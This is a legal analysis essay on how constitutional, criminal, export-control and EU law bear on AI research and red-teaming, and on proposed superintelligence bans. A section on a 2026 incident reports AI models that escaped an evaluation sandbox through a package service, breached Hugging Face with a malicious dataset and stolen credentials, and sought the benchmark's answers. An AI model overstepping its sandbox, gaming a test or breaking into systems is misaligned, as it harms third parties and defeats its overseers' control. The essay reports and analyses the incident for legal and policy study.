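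The Third Circuit's approach suggests that the answer would depend on why the weights are released. A company that releases weights so that customers can run a chatbot is mainly distributing a tool. A scientist who posts a small model's weights with a paper, so that others can check a claim about how the model works, has a much better argument that the weights are part of a scientific exchange.

Other lawyers base their arguments on what models write. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Bartholdi (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set a model's guardrails. Paradis (2024) also thinks rules aimed at language models raise urgent free speech questions, and draws on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said social media companies make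 protected editorial choices when they select and arrange posts. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue, by contrast, that models have no intentions, so their outputs aren't speech and users have no speech right to receive them.

Mark and Scher take a position between these. They think courts would protect text that a person uses a model to produce, but would not give the model rights of its own. This seems the most likely outcome, since people already have protection for what they write with other tools. But this protection would not give anyone an unlimited right to build models, just as the right to read newspapers doesn't exempt a printing plant from fire regulations.

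Mark and Scher think a licensing system for model releases would probably survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and required the government to justify each refusal. This is plausible, because the encryption rules failed because they lacked these limits. Courts have also been willing to restrict software for what it does. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, despite the argument that code is speech. Requiring a licence to *train* a model might be even easier to defend, since it would regulate the use of a very large computer before there was anything to publish.

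Safety tests often examine what a model says. If officials refuse a licence because a model explains how to make a biological weapon, a court may decide that they are targeting content and apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher respond by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent.

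*Holder* supports restrictions on releasing AI model weights less than those who cite it suggest. The law in that case covered help given to particular terrorist groups or in coordination with them, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently on any subject. A developer who publishes weights online for everyone isn't coordinating with a terrorist group, even if one downloads them. A court might accept the comparison for weapons instructions, but that would extend the case considerably.

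A law that classified AI research would face much greater problems. Mark and Scher expect courts to presume that it is unconstitutional whenever the government uses it to block a publication, unless the danger is direct, immediate and irreparable. They attribute this test to the Court rather than to Stewart, which overstates its authority, but a court would probably demand something similar. They also note that judges in the 1970s knew what a nuclear weapon could do, whereas a forecast about uncontrollable AI would be harder to prove. They therefore advise against blanket bans on publishing research.

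The suggestion that courts might give less protection to research done inside companies is doubtful. The weaker protection for "commercial speech" applies mainly to advertising and other offers to sell something, and a scientific paper doesn't become an advertisement because a company paid for it. Company researchers are easier to silence because most have signed confidentiality agreements, but those agreements are with the company, and the government can't enforce them if the company wants to publish.

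### Clear crimes and clear authority

Even a criminal law that only regulates conduct is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that it invites police and prosecutors to enforce it arbitrarily. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's ban on files that "may be used" to print a gun was unconstitutionally vague, because a file that is useful to one programmer may be useless to another.

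The Third Circuit disagreed. A law is vague when nobody can say what the prosecution has to prove. Whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, which a jury can decide with the help of experts. If the evidence is unclear, the prosecution has failed to prove its case and the defendant is acquitted.

On this reasoning, a ban on training a model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) would be clear enough, even if investigators found the total hard to measure. A ban on "dangerous AI research" probably would not be, because jurors would have to decide for themselves what counts as dangerous. Requiring proof that the accused knew the relevant facts would make a ban less vague, as the Supreme Court said of the drug analogue rule in *McFadden*, but it would not save a law that fails to specify those facts.

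Agencies also need clear permission from Congress before they decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied this "major questions" doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old clean air law to shift electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

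Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could run a general licensing system for AI or classify AI research. They considered the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that the Biden administration used to request information from AI companies. Its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence, so it is a poor basis for stopping people from releasing models. They are probably right about a general system, though export officials already have some power over who receives AI technology abroad.

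A new law would not remove every delay. By their account, White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and another 90 afterwards, and the comment period adds 30 to 60 days or more. Approval to collect information from companies can take up to 208 days. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process, since a model could be out of date before the rule covering it took effect.

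The constitutional case for licensing could weaken, though, if the agency changed its criteria every few months without consulting anyone, because it would start to look like the encryption officials who could refuse whatever worried them. Congress could reduce the problem by writing the main criteria into the statute and leaving the agency to update technical details. The agency would also generally have to give a company a hearing before revoking its licence. Courts make exceptions for emergencies, such as the seizure of spoiled food, and a dangerous model might qualify.

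### Research freedom in other constitutions

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, explicitly protects the freedom of art, scholarship, research and teaching in Article 5(3). The article contains no general permission to limit research by ordinary law, so a restriction has to protect something else the constitution protects, such as human life, dignity or the environment. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the country's genetic engineering law interfered with freedom of research, but upheld the law because it served other constitutional interests.

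German scientists therefore have a right to experiment that American scientists probably lack, and it can matter in practice. In 2008 officials in Bremen refused to renew permission for the neuroscientist Andreas Kreiter's experiments on macaques. The courts weighed animal welfare against the value and freedom of the research, and Kreiter won in 2014. But the explicit right has not made German law more permissive overall. Germany still bans embryo research, because its lawmakers regard the embryo's life and dignity as constitutional interests too.

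Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research shall be "free of constraint" and governments must respect academic freedom. Article 52 allows limits on these rights if they have a basis in law, are necessary and proportionate, and leave the essence of the right intact. The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. In 2020 the EU's highest court relied partly on Article 13 when it ruled against Hungary over a law that had driven most of the Central European University's teaching out of Budapest. That case was about a government's treatment of a university, so it is weak evidence of how the court would treat a ban on a dangerous experiment.

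International law also recognises a right to science. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires governments to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research" and gives everyone the right to benefit from scientific progress. The treaty allows legal limits that promote the general welfare and are compatible with the nature of the right. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the treaty endorsed precaution where research might cause unacceptable harm. The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so an American scientist could not use it to challenge a ban in court.

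## Which AI experiments can already break the law?

Constitutional law leaves governments a good deal of room to restrict AI experiments, and several laws already do. Legislators wrote most of them to deal with something else, such as child abuse, arms exports or hacking. As a result, some tests that make AI safer are illegal or legally risky, and some alarming accidents may not be crimes.

### Testing for child abuse images

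Child sexual abuse material is the closest AI equivalent to a Schedule I drug, because possessing it is usually a crime whatever the reason. Suppose an engineer at a US company wants to know whether its image generator can produce such material. The obvious way to find out is red-teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it do harmful or forbidden things. The engineer writes prompts to get past the model's safeguards and looks at the results. If the safeguards fail, the engineer has made an illegal image and stored it on the company's servers.

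Under federal law, knowing possession of child sexual abuse images carries up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the image shows a child under 12. The law covers computer-generated images that look just like photographs of a child, or that show an identifiable one. Someone with fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That helps a person who comes across an image by accident, but not an engineer who runs thousands of prompts to test a model. AI testers also have nowhere to apply for permission, whereas a chemist who wants to study heroin can register with the DEA.

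Courts have not made an exception for research either. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction of a radio journalist who said he had traded child sexual abuse images online while researching a story. The court held that the First Amendment gave him no defence.

Some AI-generated sexual images of children are legal in the United States. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic images of this kind made without any real child, though its ruling didn't protect obscene ones. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images, and prosecutors appealed. These rulings don't help a tester much, because a tester can't know before running a prompt whether the result will be obscene or resemble a real child from the training data.

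Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has done the most to publicise this problem. She wrote about it in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, had generated sexualised images of people without their consent. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that the law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this deters companies from testing.

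Companies and researchers can test models without generating child abuse images, but the alternatives are worse. A company can check separately whether a model produces adult pornography and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children, then guess whether it could combine the two. Researchers can also look for known abuse images in training data. David Thiel, a guest on Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, found some in a major dataset by comparing digital fingerprints, and a child protection organisation with the authority to view the images confirmed the matches. But fingerprints only identify images already catalogued, so they can't show what a model can create.

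Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects testers from prosecution if they follow set conditions. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Stanford researchers recommend the same. In 2025 Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim proposed a narrower protection for developers who screen their training data for known abuse images. No federal safe harbour for testers appears to have become law by late 2026.

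### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has created a new crime for AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse images, and a way to authorise people to test whether AI models can produce such images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating these images, or to possess or supply one. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so it covers model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence had not yet come into force in late July 2026.

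The offence targets people who further train an ordinary image generator on abuse images. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions a webpage linking to models made to depict 128 named victims, and says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". This is broadly right, because a general-purpose model isn't made or adapted to create abuse images, even if someone can misuse it that way.

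But the offence could cover a safety researcher who deliberately trains a model to make abuse images in order to build a better detector. To use one of the Act's defences, the researcher would have to prove that the work was for preventing, detecting or investigating crime. The Act also has defences for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the online safety regulator, but none for research in general.

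Older laws caused a bigger problem for ordinary red-teaming. In English law, a "legitimate reason" is a defence to possessing an abuse image but not to *making* one, and generating an image with AI counts as making it. In *Atkins v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a Bristol University lecturer claimed that his collection was for research. The judges accepted that research could be a legitimate reason, but said courts were entitled to be sceptical, and upheld the finding that the lecturer had no such reason. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from testing their models for this material or faced significant legal risk if they tried.

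Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore lets a minister create defences for authorised testers. They could test whether a model can produce abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of adults who haven't consented, or investigate whether someone built it to do so. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation, and breaking a condition can be a crime punishable by a fine. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as likely testers.

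This is effectively a licence. The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until the minister makes regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. The Act also defines testing rather narrowly, so building a new abuse-image generator to study it might not count as "testing technology". Even an authorised researcher would need to read the conditions carefully.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which police arrest a researcher who published a new model, alleging that it helped users create abuse images. The paper acknowledges that this may sound far-fetched, but argues that providers face a real legal risk, which they can reduce with targeted precautions.

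### When are model weights an export?

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US attempt to put the weights of certain advanced models on an export control list. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the rule excluded models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and models whose weights anyone can download. It lasted four months in practice, though it formally remained in place for nearly two years.

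That threshold was high for the time. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach it, so the rule wouldn't have affected a university laboratory. It also wouldn't have affected a company that published its weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and told officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)). It did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the entry for model weights.

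Under the same November rule, a company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than the equivalent of roughly 750 H100 chips to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. Officials had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that wants to run a large training experiment in Malaysia could now find no data centre there with a licence to help.

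The government could still restrict model weights after taking them off the list. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something other companies may be able to do without one. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic shut the models off for all users. The government withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after the company added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

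Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the letter was lawful. A chatbot user receives answers but never sees the weights or the source code, so it is hard to call this a "release" of the model's technology. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. But the government's own rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

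The article accepts that giving employees direct access to the weights probably is a release. The government's legal case was therefore strongest against a foreign scientist studying the model from inside the company, and weakest against ordinary customers. That is unfortunate for safety research, since many important experiments need direct access to the weights.

The letter also raises the problem of official discretion, which defeated the encryption rules in *Bernstein*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, but the letter also applied to a Canadian graduate student.

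### Can a model's answer be controlled information?

Export rules might also cover what a model writes. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answer could be controlled "technology" if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. *Just Security*, an online law journal, had published a similar argument about technical data in 2025. Export law doesn't depend on whether a person wrote the information.

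Suppose a US company tests whether its model can help someone build a uranium centrifuge, and the model gives a working method for strengthening the rotor that isn't in any published source. If a Chinese colleague reads the transcript, the company may have made a deemed export without a licence. *Harvard Law Review* objects that this theory can't justify the June letter, which targeted whole models rather than particular answers, but that objection doesn't help the company here because a specific foreign reader saw a specific answer.

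Most answers would fall outside export controls because they only repeat public information. The fundamental research exclusion does little to exempt the rest. It protects results that researchers intend to publish, and a responsible tester would keep a working centrifuge design secret, which brings the design under export control. The simplest precaution is to let only US citizens and permanent residents see the most sensitive tests, but this excludes a large share of the people qualified to run them.

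Testing AI models on nuclear weapon design raises an additional problem, since a correct design might be Restricted Data even if a model invented it. An honest tester is unlikely to face prosecution just for reading the design. But the tester can't easily find out whether it is correct, because the people who know have security clearances and the government may classify their reply.

Anthropic dealt with this by asking the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear warheads, for help. From 2024 the agency's experts tested Anthropic's models in a secure environment, and they later provided a list of warning signs that Anthropic used to build a filter. This seems the best available arrangement, but it depends on the agency having the time and willingness to help, which a university group or a small company can't count on.

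Another law restricts testers less. To convict someone of the federal crime of teaching how to make a weapon of mass destruction, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, prosecutors must show that the teacher intended the information to help commit a violent crime or knew that the recipient planned to use it for one. A scientist who reports that a model gives good advice on growing anthrax meets neither condition.

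### Red-teaming another company's model

A researcher who tests someone else's model also has to think about hacking law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and it has no exemption for research.

The legal risk depends mostly on how the researcher gets access to the model. Downloading an open model and attacking it on one's own computer involves no unauthorised access, while breaking into a company's servers to copy its weights plainly does. In the most common case, which falls between these two, a researcher with an ordinary account uses prompts to get forbidden answers, against the company's terms of use. This probably isn't a crime after *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a police officer hadn't violated the Computer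 Fraud and Abuse Act by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though he searched it for an improper purpose.

A researcher's legal position gets worse if the company notices the testing and objects. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that a business broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. A researcher who loses an account for testing and then opens another under a different name might be in the same position. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* calls AI companies' policies on outside testing "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome" and says researchers often have to choose between waiting for an unresponsive access programme and risking their accounts.

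Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. In her *New York Times* article, Pfefferkorn treats this policy as a model for AI testing and notes that it came only after Russian hackers had done serious damage (Newser). But it is only a policy, so the department can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It also covers only research on security flaws, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's racial bias or willingness to lie counts as one.

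Copyright law forbids people to break digital locks but exempts security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Copyright Office acknowledged the lack of protection for AI researchers but did not grant them an exemption. Breaking encryption to study a model's fairness is therefore probably still illegal, though it may be legal if the purpose is to study the model's security.

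### Who committed a crime at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, an OpenAI experiment led to a break-in that nobody had ordered. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages.

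The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, probably had the answers to the test. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* reports that they uploaded a malicious dataset that Hugging Face's systems processed automatically, which let them collect login details and get into internal servers. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes an account in which the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test.

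Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). It made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had carried it out. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into the systems of three organisations during security tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

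A person who knowingly did what the models did would certainly have committed a crime, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says. But the CFAA punishes people and companies, and its main offences require someone to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to send a program intending to cause damage. The Act punishes unintended damage only if the person broke in on purpose. OpenAI's engineers seem to have wanted the models to stay in the sandbox.

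Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and how the incident differs from the Morris worm, which he calls another experiment that escaped the lab. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed thousands of them. He hadn't meant to crash anything, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. He got three years' probation. The OpenAI incident differs because Morris deliberately put the worm on the internet, whereas OpenAI made a poor attempt to keep its models off it.

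A jury would need evidence that someone at OpenAI intended the access or deliberately avoided learning about it. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI must have known what would happen, because the paper introducing ExploitGym had come out in May, with OpenAI staff among its authors. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo points out that an earlier OpenAI model had solved 210 ExploitGym problems, but 90 of these didn't count because the model had used a different flaw from the one being tested. This is good evidence that the escape was foreseeable, but foreseeability is a test for negligence. Building a sandbox, even a poor one, is evidence against intent or deliberate avoidance.

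Slightly different facts could change the answer. If an engineer had seen the models inside Hugging Face's servers and let them carry on to find out how far they would get, that engineer might well have committed a crime. A company that repeated the test in the same sandbox would also find it much harder to say that it hadn't expected a break-in.

English law gives a similar result. Mondaq's *OpenAI And "Escaping" Models* argues that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 wouldn't apply because an AI agent isn't a "person" and can't form an intention. The first reason is weaker than it looks. The Act covers anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to gain unauthorised access, so a criminal who sends an AI agent to break into a bank's computers would be guilty. The main obstacle to prosecution is that no human intended the access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion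 into Hugging Face* identifies the gap more precisely by asking whether negligently or recklessly releasing such a system should be an offence.

Hugging Face could still sue for negligence. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused foreseeable harm. But the company has shown little sign of wanting to sue. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI's team and called the autonomous attack "quite mind-blowing", according to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), and the company joined OpenAI's programme for trusted users.

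Klonick thinks talk of rogue machines distracts from an ordinary failure by a company that turned off its safeguards and built a bad sandbox. She also notes that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover what companies do with models internally. Companies don't always have to tell the government about an incident like this one, as the title of Arnold and Llerena (2026), *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggests. The day after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced a bill to change that.

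### What the EU AI Act exempts

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the broadest AI law in force, exempts most research. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service.

A university can therefore train a model to deceive people and study it in the laboratory without complying with the Act. A company can do the same if it hasn't released the model. The second exemption seems to cover a test like OpenAI's on its unreleased model. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI had released that model earlier in July.

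The first exemption applies only if research is the "sole purpose", so a laboratory that later sells its model has to comply with the Act. The second, for pre-market testing, doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum to see whether they changed people's minds. If the researchers had done this in the EU, they could not have relied on the pre-market exemption, even if their purpose was academic. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, real-world testing generally requires official approval and the informed consent of the people involved.

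The third limit affects the largest models. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations in training, a tenth of the old American export threshold. The notice can be due before the model is finished. This duty doesn't forbid the training, but it is hard to reconcile with an exemption for everything that happens before release.

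Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The original list includes AI that manipulates people in seriously harmful ways, social scoring, collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading employees' or students' emotions without a medical or safety reason. Amendments in 2026 added AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

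These bans apply to selling a system, putting it into service or using it, so a psychologist can still build an emotion-reading program and test it on volunteers in a laboratory. But the exemptions only remove duties under the AI Act. A tester in Germany who prompts an unreleased model to produce child abuse images may be exempt from Article 5 and still commit a crime under German law.

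## What would a law against dangerous AI research forbid?

The EU's AI Act does not regulate most research until a model goes on the market. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make some AI experiments illegal even if nobody outside the laboratory ever used the result. None had become law by the start of December 2026.

Two of the proposals are bills in the US Congress. One, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence, which generally means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The other, from Senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI research with China. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a superintelligence ban that is designed quite differently. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation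 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Mark and Scher's paper on US constitutional law also considers how Congress could make dangerous AI research secret.

| Proposal | Trigger | Main things it would forbid | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | What the AI can do; size of the training run | Superintelligence, permanently; work on the largest models, temporarily | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | 20 years; dissolution for companies | In committee |
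| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | What the AI can do; aim of the research | Developing superintelligence; automating AI research | Home Secretary | Life; 10% of worldwide turnover for companies | Government won't back it |
| Draft international agreement | Size of the training run; research topic | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research that improves AI | National agencies and an international body | Left to each country | No government has adopted it |
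| Secrecy law for AI research (US) | Information | Passing on dangerous findings | A federal agency | Left to Congress | No bill |
| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (US) | Research partner; country | AI research with Chinese organisations; AI trade with China | Existing federal agencies | 20 years | Not passed |

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it about three weeks later with a different definition of superintelligence. Their first summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The introduced bill covers AI that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains, according to the sponsors' statement in Orlando Advocate's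 *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

Suppose a company trains a model that is as good as a competent professional at law, accounting, programming and translation, but no better. The first definition would probably have made that model illegal, and arguably some models already on sale. The second would have done so only if the model met the bill's alternative test, which covers any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

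The later statement also doesn't mention AI that someone could easily modify. That phrase would have worried anyone who publishes model weights, because a developer can't control how other people retrain a downloaded model. A 2025 bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal that would require government testing of advanced models has similar wording. But under that bill's text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a model counts as superintelligence only if it has *all* of the listed characteristics or could easily be modified to have them, whereas meeting either test is enough in the Sanders and Casar bill.

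The ban covers building, releasing, acquiring and distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report, adds owning and funding it, so an investor could break the law without doing any AI research.

The bill also targets AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. HK01's list includes unauthorised cyberattacks, which OpenAI's models had carried out against Hugging Face two months earlier. Read strictly, this part of the bill could affect more existing models than the ban on superintelligence does. But the sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal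 of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by training those capabilities out of it.

### A pause with no fixed end

The bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

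A company with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Few organisations other than large companies and governments can afford that. But fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. A graduate student who downloads an open model of this size and fine-tunes it on a few rented chips would apparently break the law too.

The pause would end when the new department is fully staffed and has issued clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That could take a long time. The Justice Department missed a six-month deadline to write rules for fentanyl research, even though it had been regulating drugs for decades. A president who disliked the law could also prolong the pause by leaving posts in the new department empty.

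After the pause, a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before starting development and get approval before releasing the model. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet, change it or make it unusable. The bill would therefore criminalise superintelligence and require a licence for advanced AI. The sponsors' summaries mention no exemption for research.

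### Is the penalty really like the one for nuclear weapons?

The longest sentence, 20 years in prison, applies to company decision-makers and to people acting outside any company, if they recklessly break certain provisions. Staff who don't make decisions could instead face a ten-year ban from working in the AI industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The company could also forfeit assets and intellectual property.

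The 20-year maximum matches the one for a related crime, supporting a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. But under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon faces 25 years to life in prison. The sponsors are therefore only partly right that their maximum is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The AI offence would be less severe but easier to commit. Most of the serious laws on dangerous materials require proof that the accused knew what they were doing, whereas the AI offence would require only recklessness, which usually means ignoring a serious risk. An executive who dismissed warnings that a training run might produce superintelligence could be guilty without wanting or expecting that result.

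### Congress and the midterms

The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Commerce Committee, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, went to the Oversight Committee. Both were still in committee in November. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described the proposal as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

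The Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, called for a pause and a superintelligence ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1". The Tom's Hardware article *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that Ansari has no committee leadership post and that voters who opposed data centres had other complaints, such as electricity bills and noise.

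The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce them again. Even if both chambers passed a new version, President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He had just announced that official documents would use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so it isn't clear that he meant the same thing as Sanders.

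### Britain's bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do

ControlAI, a campaign group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, drafted the British bill. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write it. The published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the country's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The draft doesn't compare AI with human performance or set a limit on training.

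This definition would cover a program that could defeat the army but couldn't write a decent poem, which makes sense for a security law. The trouble is that nobody can safely test whether a model meets it. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of "precursor", things that could lead to superintelligence:

- *Resources* are measurable inputs to AI development. Ministers would have to include computing power and could add others.
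- *Skills* are abilities that suggest a model is getting close to superintelligence. Ministers would have to list four: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A model has one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction.
- *Accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The one in the draft is automating AI research.

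The draft would require large suppliers of computing power to record who their customers are, how much they use and, if known, what for. All suppliers would have to report suspected crimes. Developers would have to take precautions against improving the four skills, such as filtering hacking guides out of training data. Intentionally working towards automated AI research would be a crime.

### How a British researcher could break the law

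The main offence is developing superintelligence, or helping to develop it, intentionally or recklessly. "Helping" is very broad, because it includes work meant to materially improve one of the four skills.

Suppose a London company trains a general-purpose model and finds that it is much better than the previous one at breaking into computers without human help. Although nobody wanted that improvement, a court would presume under clause 8 that the work had carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Proof that the company skipped a required precaution connected with the risk would be enough to establish recklessness, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

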